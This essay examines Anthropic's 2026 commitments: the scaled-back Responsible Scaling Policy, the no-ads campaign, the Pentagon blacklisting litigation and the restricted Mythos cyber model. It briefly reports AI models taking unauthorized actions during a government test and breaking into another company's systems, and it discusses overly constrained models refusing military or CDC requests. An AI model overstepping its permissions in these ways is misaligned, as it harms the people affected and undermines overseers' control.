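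Anthropic could not carry this out as written. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) records that it had not designed its tests in one subject area to establish the sixfold margin, and that it had finished one round of testing three days late. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, dropped the numerical margin because the science of testing could not yet support it. These lapses were small and the company disclosed them itself, but they show how little anyone knew in 2023 about measuring the thresholds that would trigger a pause.

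Anthropic called the pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in the idea. But the board could change the policy after consulting the trust, provided that Anthropic published the change before acting on it. Anthropic could also loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," and gave the example of a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. In defining how to measure a model's risk, it wrote that dangerous models from other companies would not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable, which ruled out an excuse that would become important later.

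The policy did lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its newest model posed little risk of helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. To meet the standard, it developed classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and it said that the burden on its operations was reasonable. But on May 14 it had narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated employees stealing the model's weights. Anthropic argued that theft by a few insiders would add little to the risk that ASL-3 addressed. The reasoning is plausible, but the company adopted it in the same month that the standard took effect.

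### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, contains no such general commitment.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
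|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind capabilities | Pause training or delay release | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
| If rivals are less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | The main reason for the new approach |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Conditions that Anthropic must meet before it continues | Advice to the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
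| Money for a pause | Plans and finances managed to allow for one | No promise |
| Reports to the public | Test results after release, where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months, plus a roadmap of safety goals |
| Who approves | The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust | The same, and the board and trust must also approve any risk report that relies heavily on rivals' risks |

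Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of published document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, such as attempting unusually ambitious research on security. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments" and promises to grade its own progress. A Risk Report explains what could go wrong with the company's models, including some it uses only internally, and why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. This is more than the old policy required, and Williams and Freund note that no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model capable of dramatically speeding up research and the public version leaves out important information. No model met that condition in February 2026, but in April the trust gained the power to request a review, and in October METR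 published one.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable one, or strong evidence that all competitors that will do so have their risks under control and that its own safeguards are worse. In either case, a delay would put Anthropic at relatively little disadvantage, because it would have no close rival or only careful ones. The promise does not apply if even one reckless company is close behind, which is when the temptation to cut corners would be strongest. Almost any company, even a careless one, could accept these terms, so the promise is weak evidence of Anthropic's character.

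Version 3.0 also raised the threshold for AI that does AI research. Under version 2.2, a model that could fully replace a junior researcher at Anthropic would have obliged the company to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that it was becoming hard to be sure. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with one that requires AI to compress two years of progress into one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated July, Anthropic gave an example: if models normally grew ninefold in effective scale each year, they would have to grow about 81-fold in one year. Anthropic had been publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models without waiting for them to cross the old threshold, so the public did not lose that information, but the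 company no longer has to make its case as early.

After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in April that it could pause whenever it thought fit. By July it had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. Any company is free to stop its own work, and a promise to consider doing so adds little.

### Does it help to pause alone?

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's reasons to TIME. According to Futurism, he said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." Anthropic set out the argument more fully in version 3.0, which says that the danger to the public comes from all developers together. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, it loses its ability to do safety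 research on the strongest models and leaves less careful developers to set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to show governments, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies were inconclusive too, and more powerful models had come out by the time the studies finished. Anthropic couldn't meet the strictest safeguards alone either, since the think tank RAND had concluded that security against the most capable spy agencies was "currently not possible." A pause to achieve that level of security might have lasted years.

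Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself. If declaring a model dangerous would stop the business, staff would be under pressure to find that it was not dangerous. This concern is serious and applies to every company that tests its own models. It is also a strong argument for outside testing, which version 3.0 requires only in rare cases.

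The weakness of Kaplan's argument is that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and promised to pause anyway. Anthropic says that it expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer, and that the US government has since put competitiveness first. That is a real change, but METR had warned in its 2023 document that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Anthropic gave up the promise because it feared pausing while careless rivals pressed on, but it conceded in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen."

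The argument is also much stronger against long pauses than against short ones. If Anthropic were, hypothetically, six months ahead of its nearest rival, a three-month pause would delay the world's most capable model by three months and leave Anthropic in front. If it were six months behind, the same pause would hardly affect the frontier. Kaplan's reasoning fits a company that is behind, or one facing a pause of several years. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026) that Claude was clearly at the frontier.

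Anthropic and OpenAI both tried short pauses that summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved a Claude model taking unauthorized actions during a British government test. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Neither company lost its place at the frontier, and their rivals didn't simply blaze ahead, since one of the two biggest had already paused.

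These pauses count against the claim that stopping helps nobody, though they do not refute Kaplan. They were short, they followed embarrassing accidents, and each company decided for itself when to resume. That summer Kaplan and more than 1,100 other employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing development if necessary. This is consistent with his view that companies should slow down together. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the public needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of "ad hoc decisions to slow down." Anthropic's old policy was at least an attempt to make the company's decisions predictable.

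AI companies may also be more willing to cooperate than Kaplan assumes. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. If each would slow down once the others did, a credible promise from one would be valuable to the rest, and Anthropic withdrew the most credible one available.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

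People concerned with AI safety had reason to think the promise was firm. After the first policy appeared, a critic complained that it was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Mowshowitz, who collected these exchanges, finds that unconvincing.

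Mowshowitz and Habryka complain that Anthropic benefited from the promise while it lasted. They say it won goodwill from people who might otherwise have opposed the company, and that people based career decisions on it. Ruben Bloom, also of LessWrong, recalls employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When the company did so, he says, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason to trust it. Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka argues that Anthropic should have kept the promise whatever the consequences, and Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that dropping it was right.

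Anthropic can fairly reply that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that it announced the change before it needed to use it. Williams and Freund came round to this view after a negative first reaction. As they see it, the company had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it on paper and use an escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the last. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they believed less had been lost than other critics did.

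The defense answers the charge of dishonesty, but it does not restore the value of the promise. Anthropic benefited from the promise for more than two years, while compliance was manageable, and dropped it before reaching the levels where compliance might have stopped the business. Investors do not seem to have minded, since a funding round later in 2026 valued the company at $965 billion. Any damage was to the trust of people like Habryka and Bloom, and that gives outsiders reason to discount the new commitments too.

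Anthropic could have strengthened the substitute without risking its position. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum staff or budget for its roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither measure would have depended on what competitors did. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return.

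Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an extended, costly pause. The pause that summer lasted several weeks, and customers kept the models they were already using, so it probably doesn't meet his test.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research organization that studies the power of the technology industry, raises a different objection. In *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaif and Sarah Myers West argued that AI companies and the safety groups around them had taken over the public's decision about how much risk people should have to bear. Public institutions set the limits for nuclear plants, but AI developers, they argued, set their own and then use talk of an arms race to justify loosening them.

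Khlaif and West wrote this a year before version 3.0, but it describes the revision rather well. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer now decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and they may treat other companies' recklessness as a reason to go ahead. The objection also applies to the 2023 policy, since Anthropic chose its thresholds. Mowshowitz and Habryka object to Anthropic changing its limits, while AI Now objects to Anthropic setting them itself.

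AI Now's position is less useful for deciding what a developer should do while no public limit exists. A company that stopped work until governments acted might wait for years, and Kaplan's question about its rivals would remain unanswered. But Anthropic largely accepts AI Now's principle. It wrote in version 3.0 that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems are safe and whether the proof is good enough. Williams and Freund conclude that a company that believes this should campaign for regulation much harder than Anthropic has.

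## February 2026: the Super Bowl advertisements and the Pentagon contract

In February 2026, the month it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic made two other ethical claims that reached far more people. It said that Claude would carry no advertising, and that it would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. People could respond by switching from one free app to another, and for a few weeks many seemed to. Google and OpenAI had broken earlier promises without obviously losing customers, so the response to these claims is a better test of whether consumers act on ethical claims.

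### A promise to carry no advertising

Early in 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in a low-cost tier of ChatGPT. Anthropic responded on February 4 with four commercials that mocked the idea, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). It made two of them for the February 8 Super Bowl.

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic pledged that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers would have no influence on the answers, and that Claude would not recommend a sponsor's products unasked. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant would consider stress, habits and other causes, but one with advertisers would also have a reason to look for something to sell. The user could not tell a sincere recommendation from a paid one, which makes the advice a credence good.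 Anthropic added that even advertisements kept apart from the answers do harm, because they reward a company for making conversations longer.

Anthropic wrote that it would be open about its reasons if it ever needed to revisit its pledge to keep Claude free of advertising. That is a weak condition, but the commercials made the pledge harder to drop, since rivals and journalists would replay them if Claude began showing advertisements.

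Altman called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest." In a reply quoted in Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*, he wrote that OpenAI's principles ruled out the kind of advertising Anthropic depicted. He was partly right. Entrepreneur's *Sam Altman Rants About Anthropic’s ‘Dishonest’ and ‘Authoritarian’ Super Bowl Ads* notes that OpenAI planned to put advertisements at the bottom of an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. This is much less sinister than a chatbot that turns its advice into a sales pitch. But the choice of advertisement still depends on what the user has just confided, and Anthropic's post had objected to separate advertisements too.

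Altman had a better argument about who pays. He wrote that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States, and that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people." Advertising would help OpenAI pay to serve users who can't afford a subscription. Anthropic conceded that keeping ads out of Claude had drawbacks and that other companies might reasonably decide differently.

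Altman also called Anthropic "authoritarian" for wanting to control what people do with AI. Three weeks later the US government, which had far more power to act, made much the same complaint.

### How much the commercials lifted Claude

According to an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*, Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's US App Store on the day of the game and had been in the top ten "nearly every single day" since. *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026) credits the campaign with raising Claude's daily downloads from about 62,000 to 225,000, based on estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures. Over roughly the same period, downloads fell 2 percent for ChatGPT, 12 percent for Gemini and 15 percent for xAI's Grok, so Claude's growth did not simply reflect a general rush to try chatbots.

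But this compares mid-January with mid-February, and Anthropic also released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the week before the game, as Fortune (2026) reported. Downloads had already reached 116,000 a day in early February, when Anthropic began to promote the commercials on social media. Another analytics firm, Sensor Tower, ranked Claude 124th on January 28, so it had climbed about 80 places before the game began.

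A narrower comparison gives a smaller rise. ContentGrip's *Claude’s no-ads message goes viral after Super Bowl jab at ChatGPT* reports Appfigures estimates, apparently for the United States alone, of 37,400 installations a day in the three days before the game and 49,200 a day in the three days starting on game day, a rise of 32 percent. This probably understates the campaign's effect, because the commercials were already online during the earlier three days. The 3.6-fold rise almost certainly overstates it, because it includes the effects of everything else that happened that month.

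Claude was still much smaller than ChatGPT, with its new pace putting it at about 5 million downloads in February, compared with ChatGPT's 56 million in January. App Store rankings largely reflect current download rates, so an app can pass ChatGPT in the ranking with a small fraction of its users.

### The Pentagon's demand

The fullest public account of the Pentagon dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years.

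Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and these exclusions became the red lines in the dispute. Anthropic could enforce them only through the contract, because it could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude or alter the model after delivering it.

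In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include similar wording in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines.

Anthropic had different reasons for its two red lines. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which mistakes could be so grave. A more reliable model could remove that objection, so this red line is more provisional than a refusal on principle. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not be enough.

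Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If this is accurate, the two sides largely agreed about how the military should use Claude and disagreed about who should decide. Hegseth would not let a supplier hold a veto, while Anthropic thought the law left too much open.

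The break took four days:

- On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to take Claude without the restrictions.
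- On February 26 Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
- On February 27, at 3:47 p.m., President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the military and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network.

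The government normally reserves the supply chain label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had just written the memo describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on the latest draft contract, but they never signed it. The department canceled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

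### What OpenAI signed

Altman said that OpenAI's deal contained the same core protections Anthropic had demanded, while Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater." The terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) settle much of this disagreement and show that neither man was quite right.

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes," the wording Anthropic refused. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The department writes its own policy, so it could in principle loosen the restriction. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. But the only dated reference in the published wording is to a directive on testing autonomous systems, and rules for testing such systems imply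 that the department may use them.

OpenAI relies more on a practical barrier. It provides its models only through the cloud and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This argument is convincing for a drone that loses its connection, but less so for a weapon that stays in contact with a data center.

The first version of OpenAI's contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities, so it hardly addressed Amodei's complaint about the law. Critics called the wording vague, and on March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added language prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. The Intercept (2026)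 argued that OpenAI's shifting messages only raised more questions. The new language comes close to Anthropic's red line, but it covers only intentional surveillance, and Anthropic had also said it worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

OpenAI accepted a weaker limit on weapons than Anthropic wanted and, after public pressure, a fairly similar limit on surveillance. But it got better means of enforcement than Anthropic had, because it runs its own safety filters, can update them, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. The Pentagon therefore gave OpenAI more technical control over a working system than Anthropic ever had. This is awkward for the government's case against Anthropic, which rested partly on the fear that a supplier might interfere with its model during a war.

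OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and had told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the label.

### The boycott in percentages

Many ChatGPT users were angry about OpenAI's deal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, describes posts urging people to "Cancel ChatGPT" and guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude. Some supporters of the QuitGPT boycott also objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political committee supporting Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). On February 28, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

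Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from Friday to Saturday, while its US downloads fell 13 percent and its one-star reviews rose 775 percent (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). These one-day changes look different once the baseline is known.

The fall in ChatGPT downloads followed an unusually good Friday, when they had risen 14 percent from the day before. On Saturday, the first day of the boycott, they fell to about 1 percent below Thursday's level. They fell another 5 percent on Sunday, to about 6 percent below Thursday's.

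By Lee's figures, ChatGPT received just over 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday, March 2. That was 480 percent more than on Sunday, which implies about 860 on Sunday. Sunday's total was double Saturday's, so Saturday had about 430. Saturday's total was 775 percent higher than Friday's, so Friday had about 50. Saturday's rise, the largest of the weekend in percentage terms, was therefore fewer than 400 extra reviews. Monday's 5,000 was a more substantial protest, though a campaign can produce that many reviews without changing what most users do.

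Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls, so it can only be estimated by trying different baselines. AgentWiki's *Claude App Store Surge* says ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users worldwide. A 295 percent rise means that the day's uninstalls were 3.95 times the normal number.

| Normal US uninstalls per day (assumed) | Uninstalls on February 28 | Extra uninstalls | Extra as a share of 900 million users |
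|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 79,000 | 59,000 | 0.007% |
| 200,000 | 790,000 | 590,000 | 0.07% |
| 3.05 million | 12 million | 9 million | 1% |

The last row is close to impossible. Ariel estimates that ChatGPT gained 56 million downloads worldwide in January, or about 1.8 million a day, and an app could not routinely lose 3 million installations a day in the United States alone while gaining so few. The extra uninstalls on that Saturday were therefore almost certainly well under 1 percent of ChatGPT's users. Uninstalls averaged three times their usual rate from February 28 to March 3, so if the normal rate was 200,000 a day, the extra over those four days would be 1.6 million, or 0.18 percent of users. Removing the app also doesn't close the account, so some of these people may have continued on the website.

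Sensor Tower's figures on actual use also point to a small loss. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13 percent on Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday, but Lee puts them only 2 percent below the previous week. Daily users worldwide rose 3 percent on Monday. Visits to the website fell 17 percent, but Lee seems to compare a Sunday with the Monday before it. Because people use ChatGPT for work, part of that drop may be a normal weekend decline.

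The average daily change over the previous month had been 9 percent, so the 295 percent change on the day of the deal was unusual. It is good evidence that OpenAI's decision caused a reaction, but a poor measure of how large the reaction was.

Claude's gains were easier to see because it started small. Its US downloads rose 37 percent on Friday and 51 percent on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Its in-app subscription revenue rose 28 percent and then 25 percent, so some of the newcomers paid. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger.

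It is also unclear whether the public was punishing military work itself. US downloads of Google's Gemini rose 9 percent over the same days, although Google had dropped its pledge against weapons a year earlier and the Pentagon was already offering Gemini to all its personnel. Anyone who objected to military AI had as much reason to avoid Gemini as ChatGPT. The public may have been reacting to how OpenAI behaved, since it signed within hours of a rival's punishment after Altman had publicly supported that rival, or to Trump. Claude was also rising before the break, and Al Manassa reports that it had reached sixth place on February 25.

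### Whether the new users stayed

They mostly did, but few of them seem to have left ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share of daily chatbot use in the United States fell from close to a supermajority to no more than half in the six months to March, according to Blacker (2026), an analyst at the app-data firm Apptopia. Gemini and Grok took some of that share, so Claude's popularity explains only part of the decline.

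Apptopia also measured how many people used both apps. From January to May, the share of ChatGPT's mobile users who also used Claude rose from 1.4 to 3.7 percent, and the share of Claude's mobile users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3 to 65.8 percent. Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking mobile users from ChatGPT.

These four percentages also give the relative sizes of the two audiences. For every 1,000 ChatGPT users in January, 14 also used Claude. Those 14 made up 58.3 percent of Claude's users, so Claude had about 24 users for every 1,000 of ChatGPT's. By May it had about 56. Claude's audience therefore more than doubled relative to ChatGPT's in four months, a gain that lasted beyond February.

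About 10 of Claude's 24 users in January did not use ChatGPT, and by May about 19 Claude users did not. Even if all nine additional people had left ChatGPT in protest, they would amount to less than 1 percent of its mobile users. The estimate is rough because it ignores people who switched to Gemini or gave up chatbots, but it is consistent with the calculation from uninstalls. Most people who responded to Anthropic's ethical claims added Claude to their phones and kept ChatGPT.

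### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws to impose the label. The courts have since reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law that protects military systems from sabotage | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
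| First order | March 26: suspended the label and Trump's ban | April 8: left the label in force |
| Ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The government has a serious argument. Michael told CNBC in November that most suppliers to the department build weapons, so a model they can't use for that work is a risk to the supply chain, as Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts. The ban he described, on weapons development and software for managing battles, was broader than the two red lines in the court record. He said in a declaration that at a December meeting Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its red lines if the military called for permission in real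 time. No commander would want to depend on such a call. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The government also feared that Anthropic had built undisclosed limits into Claude. Two incidents seemed to support this fear. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

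Lin found little support for the government's claims. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation. Anthropic had no way to shut down or change a model that the military was already running, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The government's only remaining argument was its lack of "trust" in Anthropic, which it based on the company's statements to the press. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before he declared it a danger.

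Lin's order does not oblige the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The company also lost some of its claims, including the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and the claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

The majority in Washington read the same incidents differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down without warning and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot switch Claude off does not fully answer this concern, because a model can refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. But any model with safety training can do this, including OpenAI's, and the military tests each Claude model before using it.

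The two courts conflict less than they appear to in how they read the two laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's reading of the first law or her view that Anthropic had no bad motive. It held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought it does. On free speech, the two courts directly disagree about why the government acted.

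The strongest objection to the government is that its response was too severe. Anthropic's lawyer argued that if the Pentagon did not trust Claude, it could stop buying it. Swingle replied that the department had to act quickly. That would justify ending the contract, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth also tried to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin found that he had no authority to do so. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to Trump, defends the Pentagon on narrower ground in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that courts may review national security claims, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

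Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons for it later, according to MeriTalk. They also warned that no company could promise to build AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to the label. The government urged the court on November 18 to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to take the case, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that had favored the executive. The court had not decided by November 20, when the article appeared.

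### How much the refusal proves

Anthropic's refusal was the best costly signal in the company's record. The contract was the smaller part of the cost, at no more than $100 million a year. Ariel estimates that Claude's mobile app was bringing in about $275,000 more a day in mid-February than a month earlier, which would come to roughly the same amount over a year. But Hegseth had described the label to Amodei two days before Anthropic refused, so the company knew it was risking far more. It later told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts, and an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr. dropped plans to invest hundreds of millions of dollars.

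Much of that loss did not happen, because Lin's injunction suspended the broadest measures within a month. Anthropic's valuation also rose during the dispute. Neither outcome was certain on February 26, and a company that cared only about profit would probably have signed.

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" the day after Anthropic refused, and in April Google accepted terms that gave it no veto, so the refusal did not start a race to the top. It had brought Anthropic both more downloads and a government blacklisting, and the blacklisting seems to have influenced its competitors more.

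Critics argue that Claude was already a military tool and that the red lines left most military work untouched. The red lines banned mass surveillance only of Americans, and they ruled out weapons that act without a person but allowed Claude to help choose targets for people to approve. In a June 2026 interview, Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International had called it an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children, and Human Rights Watch had called for a war crimes investigation. Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that any such use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

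His answer was consistent with the contract, but many people who installed Claude in February probably would not have expected it. The United States went to war with Iran on the weekend of the boycott, and the Pentagon used Claude to support its operations there even after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Anyone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude that weekend to avoid supporting a company involved in war had probably chosen the model the military was using more at the time. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

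## Claude Mythos and the charge that warnings are self-serving

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, it announced that it had built a model too dangerous to sell to everyone. Critics suspected that the warning was self-serving, because warning about a model's power also advertises the model and may persuade governments to write rules that suit the company. But a company can benefit from a true warning as easily as from a false one, so proof that Anthropic benefited would not establish that it exaggerated.

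### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, some of them unnoticed for decades. Anthropic argued that other developers would soon have similar models and that some might be less careful, so it wanted to give the people who maintain important software a head start on repairs.

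Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the general public, but it hoped to sell models of the same class once its safeguards were good enough.

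Within days of the warning, German banks were consulting the authorities about the risk, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

### "Clearly incredible marketing"

On a podcast that month, Sam Altman called the restricted release "clearly incredible marketing." He compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then saying "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million," according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He also said that some people in technology use safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands, and that OpenAI would lean toward broader releases.

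Altman was unfair about the money, since Anthropic was giving away $100 million of access. But the gift cost Anthropic only what it spent running the model, and partners who built their security work around Mythos were likely to become paying customers. Organizations outside the program also had reason to want access, because Anthropic had just told them that their software probably contained flaws its model could find. If the model was expensive to run and Anthropic was short of computing power, it might have preferred a few large customers anyway.

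Altman also had an interest, since OpenAI sells competing models, and OpenAI had faced the same accusation when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. People with less at stake had doubts too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a skeptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped," mainly because outsiders could not test the model or tell how much help people had given it. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the odds of exaggeration at "50/50," although he had made an alarmed video about the model a few days after its release.

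### What the testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute was able to test the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up from earlier models, with the largest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. But the simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run company would be. The journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that the institute could not tell whether the model could seriously damage well-defended systems.

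In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its report, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates finding a flaw in software from building a working attack that exploits it, two skills that Anthropic had praised together.

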